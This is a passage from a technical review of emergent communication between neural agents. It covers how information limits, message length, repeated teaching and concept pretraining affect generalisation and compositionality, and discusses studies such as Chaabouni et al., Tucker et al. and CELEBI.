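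Longer messages can also improve accuracy without improving structure. *CtD* (2026) reports that when recurrent agents were allowed longer messages, their accuracy kept rising in nearly every test, but measures of how well parts of the message matched parts of the meaning fell or stayed flat. Agents that sent codebook vectors scored best on both accuracy and these measures when the message had as many symbols as the phrase it described.

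Methods that look for unbroken segments can miss a regular code entirely. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2025) tested two such methods on samples of Spanish and Arabic verb forms. One was Harris's, and the other was a compression method that repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols. At best, the methods found meaningful segments in 76% of the Spanish samples and 8% of the Arabic ones. Arabic verbs interleave the consonants of the root with a pattern of vowels, so the symbols that express one meaning are not next to each other. The researchers' measure of meaningful segments also gave random messages a passing score.

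Gilberti and colleagues' agents described verb-like objects, for example one of 42 roots with one of two tenses and one of three persons, in nine-symbol messages from an alphabet of eight. The codes ranged from neatly joined segments to interleaved ones. The researchers then imitated the limits of human pronunciation by penalising two even-numbered or two odd-numbered symbols in a row. With this penalty, the compression method needed 2.3 segments per message for these objects instead of 3.3, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards joining whole segments. They also suggest that the penalty may just make messages more predictable, since a speaker that avoids it completely has about 524,000 possible messages instead of 134 million. Topographic similarity for these objects averaged 0.25 without the penalty and 0.14 with it, and almost every code scored below the Spanish and Arabic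 samples.

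## Does limiting information help agents cope with new inputs and tasks?

So far, the agents have mostly faced the kinds of input and game they trained on. Outside training, they may see new examples of a familiar kind, such as another photograph of a dog, or inputs from a different distribution, such as slides of human tissue after training on animals and vehicles. The inputs may also be familiar but the task different, with more distractors or a new question for the listener to answer.

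Limiting information could help or hurt with both new inputs and new tasks. A speaker that can send only a few bits can't describe the incidental details of its training examples, and the tests with random labels showed that a low-temperature discrete channel makes memorising harder. But the speaker may also leave out information that the new input or task requires.

### Agents that overfit to each other

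A pair can fail on new inputs of a familiar kind even when the messages contain everything the listener needs. The two terms into which *Emergent Communication* splits the training objective show why. In a reconstruction game, write $\rho(x\mid m)$ for the probability the listener gives to the right object, so that the loss in one game is $\log\frac{1}{\rho}$. Write $\rho^*(x\mid m)$ for the probability an ideal listener would give, one that knows exactly how the speaker uses each message. The loss then equals $\log\frac{1}{\rho^*}+\log\frac{\rho^*}{\rho}$, and averaging the two parts over many games gives

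$$\mathcal{L}=H(X\mid M)+\mathbb{E}\big[D(\rho^*(x\mid m)\,\|\,\rho(x\mid m))\big]$$

The first term is the information loss, which depends only on the speaker. The second is the co-adaptation loss, which is how far the real listener falls short of the ideal one.

Either term can be lower on the training objects than on all objects, so there are two ways to overfit. Suppose the agents train on rods 1 to 7 and then meet rod 8. If the speaker sends its word for rod 3, no listener can tell the two rods apart from the message, and the information loss rises. If the speaker sends a word it has never used, the message identifies the rod, but the listener never learned what the word means, and the co-adaptation loss rises.

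To measure the two losses, the researchers froze both agents and trained a fresh listener on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The fresh listener's loss is an estimate of the information loss, and subtracting it from the original listener's loss gives the co-adaptation loss. To estimate the information loss on unseen objects, they trained the fresh listener on all the objects, because one trained only on the unseen objects would have memorised them.

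In the standard set-up, where both agents learn together throughout, poor generalisation came mostly from the co-adaptation loss. The researchers then replaced the listener after every update of the speaker. They trained each new listener until its loss on held-out objects stopped falling, and the speaker learned from it only after that. Codes that developed this way generalised better.

Neither step penalised message information. The information loss equals $H(X)-I(X;M)$, so it rewards the speaker for sending more information, and a complexity penalty directly opposes it. The penalty could still reduce co-adaptation overfitting indirectly, since a listener with fewer words to learn hears each one more often. But the remedy that worked changed how the listener learns and did not limit how much information the speaker could send.

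### A bound on the gap between training and use

*Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking* (Xiao, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for new inputs of a familiar kind, in a setting where agents manage a mobile network together. Each agent's loss combines a term for its own task, a reward for messages that carry task-relevant information, and a complexity penalty that uses the same kind of upper bound as VQ-VIB.

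The theorem limits the generalisation error, the gap between an agent's average loss on its $n$ training examples and its expected loss on fresh ones. It has a free parameter, and setting that to 2 gives its simplest form. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\delta n}}\;e^{D_2/2}$$

Here $D_2$ is a Rényi divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that weighs large discrepancies more heavily. It compares the network weights that training produces with a prior distribution over weights. (The theorem as printed has a smaller exponent than its own proof supports, and this version follows the proof.)

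The bound assumes that training examples and later examples come from the same distribution, so it does not apply to agents trained on animal images and then tested on tissue slides. It also assumes that extreme losses are at least as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A loss that always lies between 0 and 1 meets this assumption with $\sigma=0.5$, but an uncapped logarithmic loss may not.

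With that $\sigma$, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the fraction in front is 0.045. The gap can't exceed 1 for such a loss, so the bound is informative only when $D_2$ is below about 6.2 nats. For a network with thousands of weights, the divergence from a distribution chosen without seeing the data will usually be much larger.

The larger problem is that $D_2$ concerns weights and the penalty concerns messages. Xiao and colleagues remark that a smaller divergence corresponds to less complex messages, but they do not prove it. An untrained speaker, whose weights come straight from the prior, may already send different messages for different inputs, while a speaker whose weights have moved far from the prior may send the same word for every input.

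Their experiments do not fill this gap. On a hardware prototype carrying traffic from five smartphone apps, one agent predicted the traffic and signalled to another, which allocated the network's resources. The difference between training and inference accuracy was smaller than for a baseline that trained its communication separately with an autoencoder. But the two systems differ both in whether communication and task train together and in the information terms, so the result can't be attributed to the complexity penalty. The researchers also do not calculate the value of the bound.

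### Kinds of thing the agents have never seen

In *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) found that putting more weight on informativeness helped VQ-VIB agents with novel inputs and more challenging tasks. Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe in detail an experiment of this kind that used the ManyNames photographs.

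The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the 442 most common English names for the photographs and trained the agents only on pictures with those names. The test set contained only pictures that none of the 36 or so volunteers had given a training name. If "dog" was a training name, for example, the test excluded any picture that even one volunteer had called a dog. The researchers set the weight on utility to 1 and the weight on complexity to 0.01, varied the weight on informativeness, and trained five pairs of agents at each setting.

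Accuracy on the unseen kinds of object rose with the informativeness weight for every type of speaker, although it levelled off for some. Speakers that were equally informative, as measured by reconstruction error, were about equally accurate whatever their type. The weaker types did worse because they could not learn highly informative codes.

At a low informativeness weight, many of the VQ-VIB speaker's symbols were used most often for shirts, so the speaker seems to have been choosing among them almost at random. At a higher weight, it had symbols for doughnuts and for horses. When the speaker saw a sheep, which was not among its training names, it used a symbol close to those for dogs and horses. The researchers compare this to young children extending a known word to a new object.

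In these experiments, generalisation improved as the messages carried more information. The complexity weight never changed, so the results can't show that compression helped. The extra information was useful because of how the training game worked. The target and the distractor never shared an English name, so a speaker trained only to win could use one symbol per training name, and that code would have no symbol for a new kind of object, such as a sheep. Reconstruction makes the speaker describe what a picture looks like, which still works when the kind of object is new.

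The "unseen" test objects were new to the speaker and listener, but the vision network that described them was trained with labels, probably on many of the same objects.

### Playing with an English speaker

Researchers can also test a code by giving a trained agent a new partner. Tucker and colleagues fitted a linear map between the agents' codebook vectors and GloVe vectors for the English names of the same pictures. They then simulated an English speaker by sampling one of the names volunteers had given the target, used the map to translate it into the agents' code, and had the trained listener try to pick the target.

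Success rose as the agents' code became more complex, then levelled off once the code was as complex as English names. Simpler codes lost distinctions that the English speaker was making. More complex codes didn't help, because a listener that can tell breeds apart still can't learn the breed from the word "dog".

The listener could therefore still understand a translated word when messages carried more detail than English, although the extra detail reduced the correlation with GloVe distances. A penalty would be useful here mainly to keep message complexity near the human level.

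### Bits that are almost always zero

Schoots and Cope (2023), in *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, studied which parts of a message still work when the data distribution changes. If a rare tree appears in only one training photograph, the speaker may learn to flag the exact pixels of that tree and fail to recognise such a tree anywhere else. The speaker gets far more practice with a feature that appears in half the photographs. If so, the entropy of each bit on the training data should indicate how well that bit will work on other data.

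Their speaker described a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, in a message of 64 to 512 bits. The listener had to pick out the photograph from 3 to 20 candidates. Of the 54 pairs, 51 learned the game. After training, the researchers hid up to a quarter of the bits by setting them to 0.5. They chose the bits with the lowest entropy, the bits with the highest entropy, or random bits. They then tested the pairs on microscope slides of colorectal tissue, handwritten digits and photographs from a plant-health collection. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

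| Bits hidden | Familiar photographs | Tissue slides | Handwritten digits | Plant photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 | −2.0 | +9.4 | +3.0 |
| Random | +2.5 | +3.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 | −7.8 | −16.6 | −18.5 |

Hiding the high-entropy bits did the most damage, as expected, since those bits carry the most information. The case against low-entropy bits is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Compared with hiding random bits, hiding low-entropy bits gave much better results on the digits, slightly better results on the plants, and worse results on the tissue slides and the familiar photographs. The changes varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations of 5 to 24 points.

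Hiding random bits helped in every column, even on the training distribution, and Schoots and Cope write that they do not understand why it helped there. Hiding low-entropy bits had a clearer benefit for pairs trained with only 3 or 5 candidates. Pairs trained on harder games were less accurate in general, so the researchers could not tell whether difficulty itself made the difference.

If rare bits generalise poorly to new inputs and tasks, a penalty on total entropy is an imprecise remedy, because it doesn't control how the entropy is spread across bits. Two independent bits that are each on half the time have a total entropy of 2 bits, as do seven independent bits that are each on 5% of the time (0.29 bits each). The penalty is the same for both codes, although the second consists entirely of rare bits. Agents can also respond to the penalty by keeping a rare bit constant, which prevents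 that bit from misleading the receiver.

Using shorter messages seems to avoid the problem. In messages of 8, 16 or 32 bits, every bit had an entropy above 0.8, and rare bits appeared only in longer messages. Schoots and Cope hid bits only after training, so their results don't show which way an entropy penalty would affect agents.

### Harder games

Tucker and colleagues trained their ManyNames agents with two candidate pictures and also tested them with 16 and 32. Accuracy fell with more candidates, as expected, but VQ-VIB stayed ahead of the other discrete speakers. The biggest improvement came from letting the speaker send more, with four codebook vectors per message instead of one. With four vectors, VQ-VIB agents picked the right picture of an unseen kind from 32 candidates about 60% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. That was more than three times as often as one-hot or prototype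 speakers in similar tests.

The weights in the VQ-VIB objective fix the trade-off between information and brevity during training. Samiei and colleagues argue that this prevents a speaker from adapting when a particular game needs a finer description. Their speaker first learns by self-play, which gives it a listening part that it can use to adjust its code during a game. Before sending a message, it checks whether its listening part can match the message to the target and not to the other candidates. It then adjusts the network weights that produce its messages and tries again, for up to 300 steps. The real listener stays fixed and gives no feedback.

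The agents trained with messages of three or four symbols. Unadapted agents did badly on the test with photographs of the same kind of thing. The researchers also used everyday scenes with similar-looking distractors, and pictures of digits and shapes that contained two objects where the training pictures had one. The table compares the same quantised speaker with and without adaptation. Message lengths are in brackets, and the researchers chose one length per setting using the speaker's internal score.

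| Test | No adaptation | Adapting to the current candidates | Adapting to the test set as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 48% (8) | 59% (10) | 57% (10) |
| Two shapes | 48% (8) | 56% (7) | 51% (8) |
| Photographs of the same kind of thing | 44% (6) | 71% (6) | 69% (5) |
| Similar everyday scenes | 50% (8) | 67% (6) | 58% (8) |

The adapted speaker chose longer messages only on the two-digit test. On the photographs, accuracy rose by 27 points with messages of the same length. The original code had enough capacity to tell the photographs apart but used its symbols for distinctions that were useless among pictures of the same kind.

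Part of the gain comes from extra information. A speaker that adapts to the current candidates can use the exact distractors the listener will see, which the unadapted speaker ignores. Adapting to the test set as a whole removes most of this advantage and cuts the gain on everyday scenes from 16 points to 8. Adaptation is also slow, raising the time per message on the digits from 0.15 to 44 milliseconds.

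The procedure has its own form of co-adaptation overfitting, because the speaker optimises its messages for an internal listener that is similar but not identical to the real one. Accuracy rose with the number of steps up to a point, then fell as the messages came to suit the internal listener better than the real one. When the researchers let the whole speaker adapt, including its internal listener, the results were unstable or much worse, because the listener that the messages were optimised for could now change too.

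### New questions with few examples

In all the tests so far in this section, the listener already knew the code. The case for compression is strongest when a listener has to learn what the words mean from a few examples.

Suppose a new listener hears the speaker's words for the eight rods and must answer a question about each rod. It gets one labelled rod for each possible answer, and guesses when it hears a word without a label. The table gives its accuracy for two questions, both with these labels and with every rod labelled.

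| Words in use | "Short or long?", one label per answer | "Short or long?", all labels | "Odd or even?", one label per answer | "Odd or even?", all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 4 (neighbouring pairs) | 75% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 (1 to 4, 5 to 8) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two-word code is ideal for the first question because each label covers half the rods, but it is useless for the second, however many labels the listener gets. With the eight-word code and plenty of labels, the listener can answer both questions perfectly.

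Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They trained image encoders, which play the speaker's part, for a fine-grained classification task. They then gradually raised a penalty until the messages carried no information, saving encoders along the way. For each saved encoder, they trained a new classifier to answer a coarser question, using between 1 and 50 labelled examples per answer. With one example per answer, the best level of complexity depended on the question.

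| Pictures | Classes in the first task | New question | Effect of simplifying the code, one example per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 10 | Top, shoe or other | Accuracy rose to about 70%, then fell |
| Everyday objects | 100 | Living or not | Accuracy rose to about 70%, then fell |
| Everyday objects | 100 | Which of 20 groups | Accuracy fell throughout |
| Wild species | 1,010 | Plant, animal or fungus | Accuracy rose through most of the range, then fell |

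Merging categories explains both the rise and the fall. In the clothing pictures, the encoder at low complexity used a single codebook entry for T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses. Merging the first four helps a classifier identify tops, because one labelled shirt then covers them all. But dresses belonged under "other", so including them guarantees mistakes. With the wild species, the simplest codes had one entry for plants and one for animals, but none for fungi.

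With 50 examples per answer, the benefit mostly disappeared, and the most complex encoder was close to the best choice. With more data, continuous codes did better than discrete ones.

Peng and colleagues also got better results from penalising choice entropy than from the usual complexity penalty. On the clothing question with one example per answer, the best accuracy was about 70% for their encoder with the entropy penalty and about 55% for the original VQ-VIB with the complexity penalty. The complexity penalty encourages inconsistent choices, which are a problem for a classifier with one labelled example per answer because the encoder may give the next shirt an entry the classifier has never seen.

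Every new question in these experiments grouped classes that the encoder had already learned to separate in the first task. Peng and colleagues explicitly assume that the original labels contain all the relevant information about the new ones. Their results therefore apply to questions like "short or long?" but not to questions like "odd or even?" when the encoder has merged neighbouring rods.

Someone also has to choose how complex the encoder should be. With five or fewer examples per answer, neither taking the most complex encoder nor testing each one on held-out examples reliably found the best. Peng and colleagues therefore asked 80 people, in four groups of 20, to choose which of four saved versions of an encoder best matched a given grouping of the clothes. Some saw pictures of what the codebook entries stood for, and others saw only a graph of reconstruction error.

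For the "top, shoe or other" question, 11 of the 20 people (55%) who saw pictures from Peng and colleagues' encoder chose the best version, against 2 of the 20 (10%) who saw its error graph. Chance would be 25%, so the graph was misleading, and many of its viewers chose a more detailed version than the task needed. People who saw pictures from the original VQ-VIB encoder did no better than chance. This was the only one of the study's three questions for which the most detailed version was the wrong answer, so the evidence that people can judge the right level of detail rests on a single case.

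Sending several codebook vectors per message raised accuracy on unseen kinds of object in Tucker and colleagues' study, but lowered accuracy after training on few examples in Peng and colleagues' study. Tucker and colleagues' listener could already interpret the code, and each extra vector gave it more information for telling 32 pictures apart. Peng and colleagues' new classifier had to learn what the messages meant from a few labelled examples, and each extra vector multiplied the number of combinations that might be missing from those examples.

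Informativeness therefore helps more than compression when the partners share a code and the situation demands finer distinctions, as in the tests on unseen kinds of object and on harder games. Compression helps when labels are scarce and the new question is coarser than the old one, but only down to the level of detail that the question requires. A single fixed weight on complexity can't suit both cases. If a speaker has merged neighbouring categories to make its words quick to learn, its messages no longer distinguish them. Samiei and colleagues' kind of adaptation can recover that distinction only if the speaker can still perceive it.

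## Does a tighter channel produce codes that express new combinations?

A speaker that has talked about blue circles and red squares may later see a blue square. If its code is compositional, with one part for colour and another for shape, it can describe the blue square by combining two parts it already uses. According to *CtD*, a key assumption in the field is that a discrete channel with limited capacity helps produce such a code. The reasoning is that agents without room for an arbitrary word per object will have to name attributes separately.

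### Sixteen words or eight parts

Two agents could describe objects in four colours and four shapes with an arbitrary code of 16 words, one per object. They could also use a compositional code, with four symbols for colours and four for shapes, where each message contains one of each. If training covers 12 of the 16 objects, including every colour and every shape, the arbitrary code has no words for the other four, and the listener wouldn't understand any the speaker made up. The compositional code already covers them, because the two agents have practised all eight symbols.

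A limit on symbols doesn't force agents into the compositional code. Eight symbols can form 64 two-symbol messages, and the speaker could assign a different one at random to each of the 16 objects. A penalty on complexity doesn't favour the compositional code either, because if the objects are equally common, both codes carry 4 bits and incur the same penalty.

The agents have to remember more to use the arbitrary code than the compositional one. The arbitrary code has 16 entries of 4 bits each, or 64 bits. The compositional code has eight entries of 2 bits each, or 16 bits, plus the rule that colour comes first.

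A tight channel can even favour arbitrary words. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of five colours and five shapes. Numbering the 25 objects takes 5 bits, while numbering colour and shape separately takes 3 bits each, or 6 in total. But the arbitrary code needs 25 memory slots and the compositional code only 10. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* proves a similar point. If agents train on a tenth of the objects and have an alphabet of at most ten symbols, the shortest messages that distinguish the training objects are too short for a code that gives each attribute its own part of the message.

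### Looking for the range where composition appears

Resnick and colleagues predicted that compositional codes would appear within a range of network sizes. A network with too few weights can't learn even the rules of a compositional code, and one with enough weights to store every training example doesn't need them. The channel also has to be wide enough to give each object a distinct message.

One study tested this question in a reconstruction game with a million objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values. Messages were strings of 19 to 25 bits, and the networks had between about 72,000 and 1.5 million weights. Telling a million objects apart takes 20 bits. A code that gives each attribute its own bits needs 24, four for each attribute, because three bits can distinguish only eight values. The researchers kept certain pairs of values from appearing together in training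 and then tested the agents on objects that combined them.

They measured compositionality with residual entropy. This method divides the bits of the message among the attributes so that as little uncertainty as possible remains about each attribute once its bits are known. The score is 0 if each attribute has its own bits that fully identify it, and 1 if the bits reveal nothing about the attributes.

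The experiments confirmed the lower limit, as no network succeeded with 20 bits or fewer. Smaller networks needed more bits than larger ones. With at least 22 bits and more than about 366,000 weights, agents almost always handled the withheld combinations. At 24 bits, every network size above the minimum could produce a perfectly compositional code.

The experiments did not find the upper limit. A few runs memorised, including one in which a network with 971,400 weights got all of the training objects right and none of the held-out ones. But memorisation did not become common with larger networks or in a simpler game with four attributes. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the networks may still have been too small to memorise the whole list, or that the training method may favour composition.

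These results don't favour a tight channel. A channel of 22 or 23 bits is too narrow to give each attribute its own bits, yet the larger networks' codes still expressed new combinations. Fully compositional codes became possible only at 24 bits. The training objective also penalised information, but with the same weight in every run, so the experiment can't show what a higher penalty would do.

### Generalising without separate parts

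*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes the simplest test of compositionality as whether agents that have seen other blue things and other squares can refer to blue squares the first time they see them. A code can pass this test without being compositional, so Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues measured the structure of codes separately in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020). They used topographic similarity, which captures whether similar objects get similar messages, and introduced two other scores.

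Positional disentanglement is high when each position in the message is about a single attribute. For the symbol $s_j$ in position $j$ of a message of length $L$, let $a_j$ be the attribute it reveals most about and $b_j$ the runner-up:

$$\text{posdis}=\frac1L\sum_j\frac{I(s_j;a_j)-I(s_j;b_j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement replaces each position with a count of how often a given symbol occurs anywhere in the message. It suits codes in which order doesn't matter, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

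If the four colours and the four shapes are each numbered from 0 to 3, a code whose first symbol gives the colour and whose second gives the shape has a positional disentanglement of 1. If the second symbol instead gives the sum of the two numbers, wrapping around to 0 after 3, that symbol alone reveals nothing about the colour or the shape. Its term is therefore 0, and the score falls to 0.5. The code still follows a rule, though, and agents that have learned to subtract can use it for colour-shape pairs they have never seen.

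Chaabouni and colleagues had agents play a reconstruction game with objects that had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. They trained the agents on 90% of the combinations and tested them on the rest, counting only runs with more than 99.9% training accuracy.

Agents generalised when the set of objects was large and varied. Accuracy on new combinations was zero with two attributes of ten values each, and about 93% with 100 values each. Part of the difference comes from how densely the examples cover the possible combinations. When the researchers drew the same number of objects, 10,000, from sets with 140 and 200 values per attribute, each value appeared with a smaller share of the other attribute's values, and accuracy fell to 67% and 23%.

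Narrowing the channel did not help agents express new combinations. With 10,000 objects and exactly 10,000 possible messages, no run succeeded even in training. For the larger object sets, agents needed on average at least 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects, and much wider channels did no harm. However, topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement tended to be higher in narrow channels. Chaabouni and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the measures, although it could also be a real effect of capacity.

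Compositionality barely predicted generalisation. Across runs of the same setting, accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with at least one of the three compositionality measures in only four of 141 settings, roughly what chance would produce. This test is weak, because with about ten runs per setting, a correlation had to be near 0.8 to be significant. The spread of scores within a single setting is better evidence. The middle column of the table covers codes for two attributes with 100 values each, and the last column covers all settings.

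| Measure | Scores of codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations | Share of codes scoring above 0.5 that exceeded 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Positional disentanglement | 0.02 to 0.72 | 90% |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.03 to 0.40 | 50% |
| Topographic similarity | 0.11 to 0.64 | 11% |

A high positional score therefore makes generalisation very likely, but a low one doesn't rule it out.

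One code, which used three-symbol messages and had a positional score of 0.70, was partly structured. The listener got the first attribute right 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute right 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. Adding the first symbol raised accuracy on each attribute to 100%. Another code scored only 0.05 and generalised just as well. When any one of its symbols was scrambled, the listener got both attributes right at most 8% of the time.

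### What new learners change

Compositional codes have a clearer advantage when a new agent has to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues froze speakers whose codes generalised well and trained new listeners on their messages. With three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100, positional disentanglement correlated with learning speed at 0.87 for a listener like the original, 0.71 for a smaller one and 0.35 for one with a different architecture. Its correlations with accuracy on unseen combinations were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50 for the same three listeners. The other two measures of compositionality gave almost the same figures. The link weakened as messages grew longer, and with 12-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 50, most of the correlations were no longer significant.

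Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, object that the advantage depends on the task. In their two experiments, non-compositional codes sometimes generalised as well as or better than compositional ones, and agents sometimes learned them as fast or faster. The sum code above shows how this can happen. A listener that must report the sum of the colour and shape numbers can read it directly from the second symbol, whereas with the fully separated code it has to learn to add.

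Even in games about naming attributes, compositional codes are not always the fastest to learn. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) compared them with arbitrary codes and with codes that agents had invented. Agents learned the compositional codes in the fewest training steps in almost all cases. But with one input representation, listeners learned the invented codes faster, and with images, speakers learned the invented and compositional codes about equally fast.

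Iterated learning, the repeated teaching of new agents that Carlsson and colleagues used for colour names, favours codes with this advantage. If each learner hears messages for only some of the objects, it never learns the arbitrary words for the rest. The table gives the average share of the 16 coloured shapes that a learner can name after hearing messages for a random selection of them, assuming the learner knows which symbol gives the colour.

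| Objects heard | Arbitrary code | Compositional code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 53% |
| 8 | 50% | 92% |
| 12 | 75% | 99.9% |

If objects have four attributes with ten possible values each, there are 10,000 possible objects. A learner that hears messages for 100 of them can name only those 100 in an arbitrary code, but almost all 10,000 in a compositional one. *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020) cites theoretical work with the same pattern. A compositional code has a large advantage only when objects have many attributes or values, and the size of the advantage depends on how small a share of the objects each learner encounters. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) applied iterated learning to neural agents playing referential games.

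### Three pressures in CELEBI

*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* presents CELEBI, a method that adds repeated teaching and two other pressures to a reconstruction game. The agents describe images from two datasets, Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room) and MPI3D (a robot arm with objects). The channel is deliberately large, with messages of ten symbols from an alphabet of 15.

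- **Decoding at each step.** The listener rebuilds the image after every symbol, much like Rita and colleagues' impatient listener. Each error counts 1.5 times as much as the one before, so the last accounts for about a third of the total weight.
- **Repeated teaching.** After each round of play, a new speaker learns from the old pair. It doesn't have to copy the old messages, only to make the old listener produce the same final image.
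- **A reward for variety.** While learning, the new speaker earns a reward for sending different messages for different images. The paper shows that this approximately raises a lower bound on message entropy, so it pushes in the opposite direction from a penalty on information.

In the table, useful length is the number of symbols the listener needs before its error falls below a set threshold. Lower is better for both useful length and error.

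| Version | Shapes3D: topographic similarity | Shapes3D: useful length | Shapes3D: final error | MPI3D: topographic similarity | MPI3D: useful length | MPI3D: final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 0.244 | 10.0 | 0.212 | 0.133 | 9.3 | 0.015 |
| Decoding at each step | 0.270 | 7.5 | 0.238 | 0.137 | 6.6 | 0.015 |
| Teaching by copying messages | 0.257 | 9.9 | 0.200 | 0.135 | 9.7 | 0.016 |
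| Teaching by matching the final image | 0.283 | 10.0 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 9.7 | 0.020 |
| All three pressures | 0.292 | 7.0 | 0.194 | 0.153 | 9.0 | 0.020 |

Decoding at each step reliably shortened the useful part of the message, but it raised topographic similarity significantly only on Shapes3D. Matching the final image did significantly better than copying messages on MPI3D (p = 0.0007) but not on Shapes3D (p = 0.26). The contribution of the variety reward is unknown because the researchers report no version with only the other two pressures. It beat another reward for variety on Shapes3D (0.292 against 0.256), but not significantly on MPI3D.

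The strongest objection is that the gains are small and rest mainly on one measure. Four other measures of regularity showed no clear trend. The paper attributes this to the measures' assumption that each attribute occupies a single position. On MPI3D, structure increased but reconstruction got slightly worse, so the more regular code did not describe the scenes better.

### Learning the concepts first

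Composition through Decomposition, the method in *CtD*, trains agents on single concepts before combinations of concepts. In the first step, the speaker sees 20 objects that share one concept, such as being blue. It averages its representations of them and sends the codebook vector nearest to that average. The listener has to pick out another object with that concept from among 20 distractors. In the second step, the objects share several concepts, and the speaker sends as many codebook vectors as there are shared concepts. The test uses combinations that never appeared in training.

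The table compares agents that skip the first step, agents that do only the first step, and agents that do both steps. The matching score is based on the best one-to-one pairing of symbols with human concepts, and is 1 when every symbol corresponds to a single concept.

| Data | Accuracy: second step only | Accuracy: first step only | Accuracy: both steps | Matching: second step only | Matching: both steps |
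|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial objects, five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes, four attributes | 26% | 81% | 99% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| QR codes for the artificial objects | 98% | 48% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Nearly all of the agents' ability to describe new combinations comes from the first step, in which they learn single concepts. On the artificial objects and the digits, agents that had learned only single concepts described new combinations at least as well as agents with further training. The first step depends on averaging 20 objects, which keeps what they share and blurs the rest. When the speaker saw one artificial object at a time, the measures of compositionality fell almost to chance.

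The QR codes encode the same five words used for the artificial objects, but changing one word alters the whole pattern, so no part of the image stands for a single attribute. Agents still succeeded with an unstructured code. In one case, changing "ceramic" to "leather" replaced all five symbols in the message. On everyday photographs, the first step raised accuracy only from 63% to 65% and the matching score from 0.58 to 0.64.

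The first step matters less for accuracy than the results in the table suggest. On the artificial objects, Gumbel-Softmax agents that skipped it were 99% accurate on new combinations, though their matching score was only 0.23. The poor results without the first step on these objects reflect how hard it is to train a codebook from scratch. The first step did help on the coloured shapes, where Gumbel-Softmax agents that skipped it were only 23% accurate.

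The main objection is that the experimenters supply the concepts. They sort the training images by concept and match the codebook size to the number of concepts and the message length to the number of concepts in each description, the length at which codebook agents do best. In tests with single digits, a codebook that revives unused entries kept its accuracy when it had 20 entries for ten digits, but its matching score fell from 1 to 0.67 as synonyms appeared. According to *CtD*, an essential next step is to show that the speaker can find the concepts without supervision.

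### Is an information limit enough?

The evidence suggests that a tighter channel does not produce codes that express new combinations. On the artificial objects, agents with and without the first step had the same limits of 50 codebook entries and five symbols per message, but accuracy was 100% with the step and 25% without it. The training data made the difference. In the study by Chaabouni and colleagues, narrow channels prevented agents from learning at all.

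These experiments vary the size of the channel, and a penalty on complexity might have a different effect. The available evidence is discouraging. *CtD* cites a 2022 study by Xu and colleagues of autoencoders trained with a penalty on information, in which increasing the pressure towards separate features made generalisation to new combinations worse. The 16-object example also gives a reason not to expect much from such a penalty, since the penalty is the same for arbitrary and compositional codes.

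Varied data most reliably helps agents describe new combinations, whether or not their code has separate parts. Agents need some further pressure to develop a code that does. Replacing learners over time is the closest to the original idea of a tight channel, but it limits how many examples each learner gets, not how many bits each message carries. Limiting examples does distinguish compositional codes from non-compositional ones, because a learner can work out a compositional code from far fewer examples. In CELEBI, however, teaching a new speaker in each round produced only modest gains, and each new speaker had access to the whole training set.

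## Do these findings hold for larger teams and for language-model agents?

The experiments so far mostly involve two networks that exchange one message and then start a new game. Agents in a team act over many steps, hear from several others at once, and need different information as the situation changes. Unlike these networks, language-model agents can already describe things in English, and they usually learn a new code from a record of past games, without any change to their weights.

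### A bottleneck on a team's messages

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment and learn from rewards. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, designed a method for teams whose link has limited bandwidth. Agent $i$ combines its own observation with what it has heard into an input $h_i$, then chooses an action $a_i$ and a message $m_i$, which is a list of continuous numbers. Another network, the scheduler, blends everyone's messages into one for each agent. During training, a critic (a network that predicts future reward) sees every agent's inputs and actions. After training, the agents have only their own observations and the blended messages. Each agent maximises

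$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_1,\dots,h_n,a_1,\dots,a_n)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(p(m_i\mid h_i)\,\|\,r(m_i))\big]$$

where $Q_i$ is the critic's prediction. The second term is the variational bound on complexity that VQ-VIB also uses, with a bell curve for $r$. The scheduler pays a similar charge for the information in its blends. The objective has no informativeness term, so a bit is worth sending only if it earns reward.

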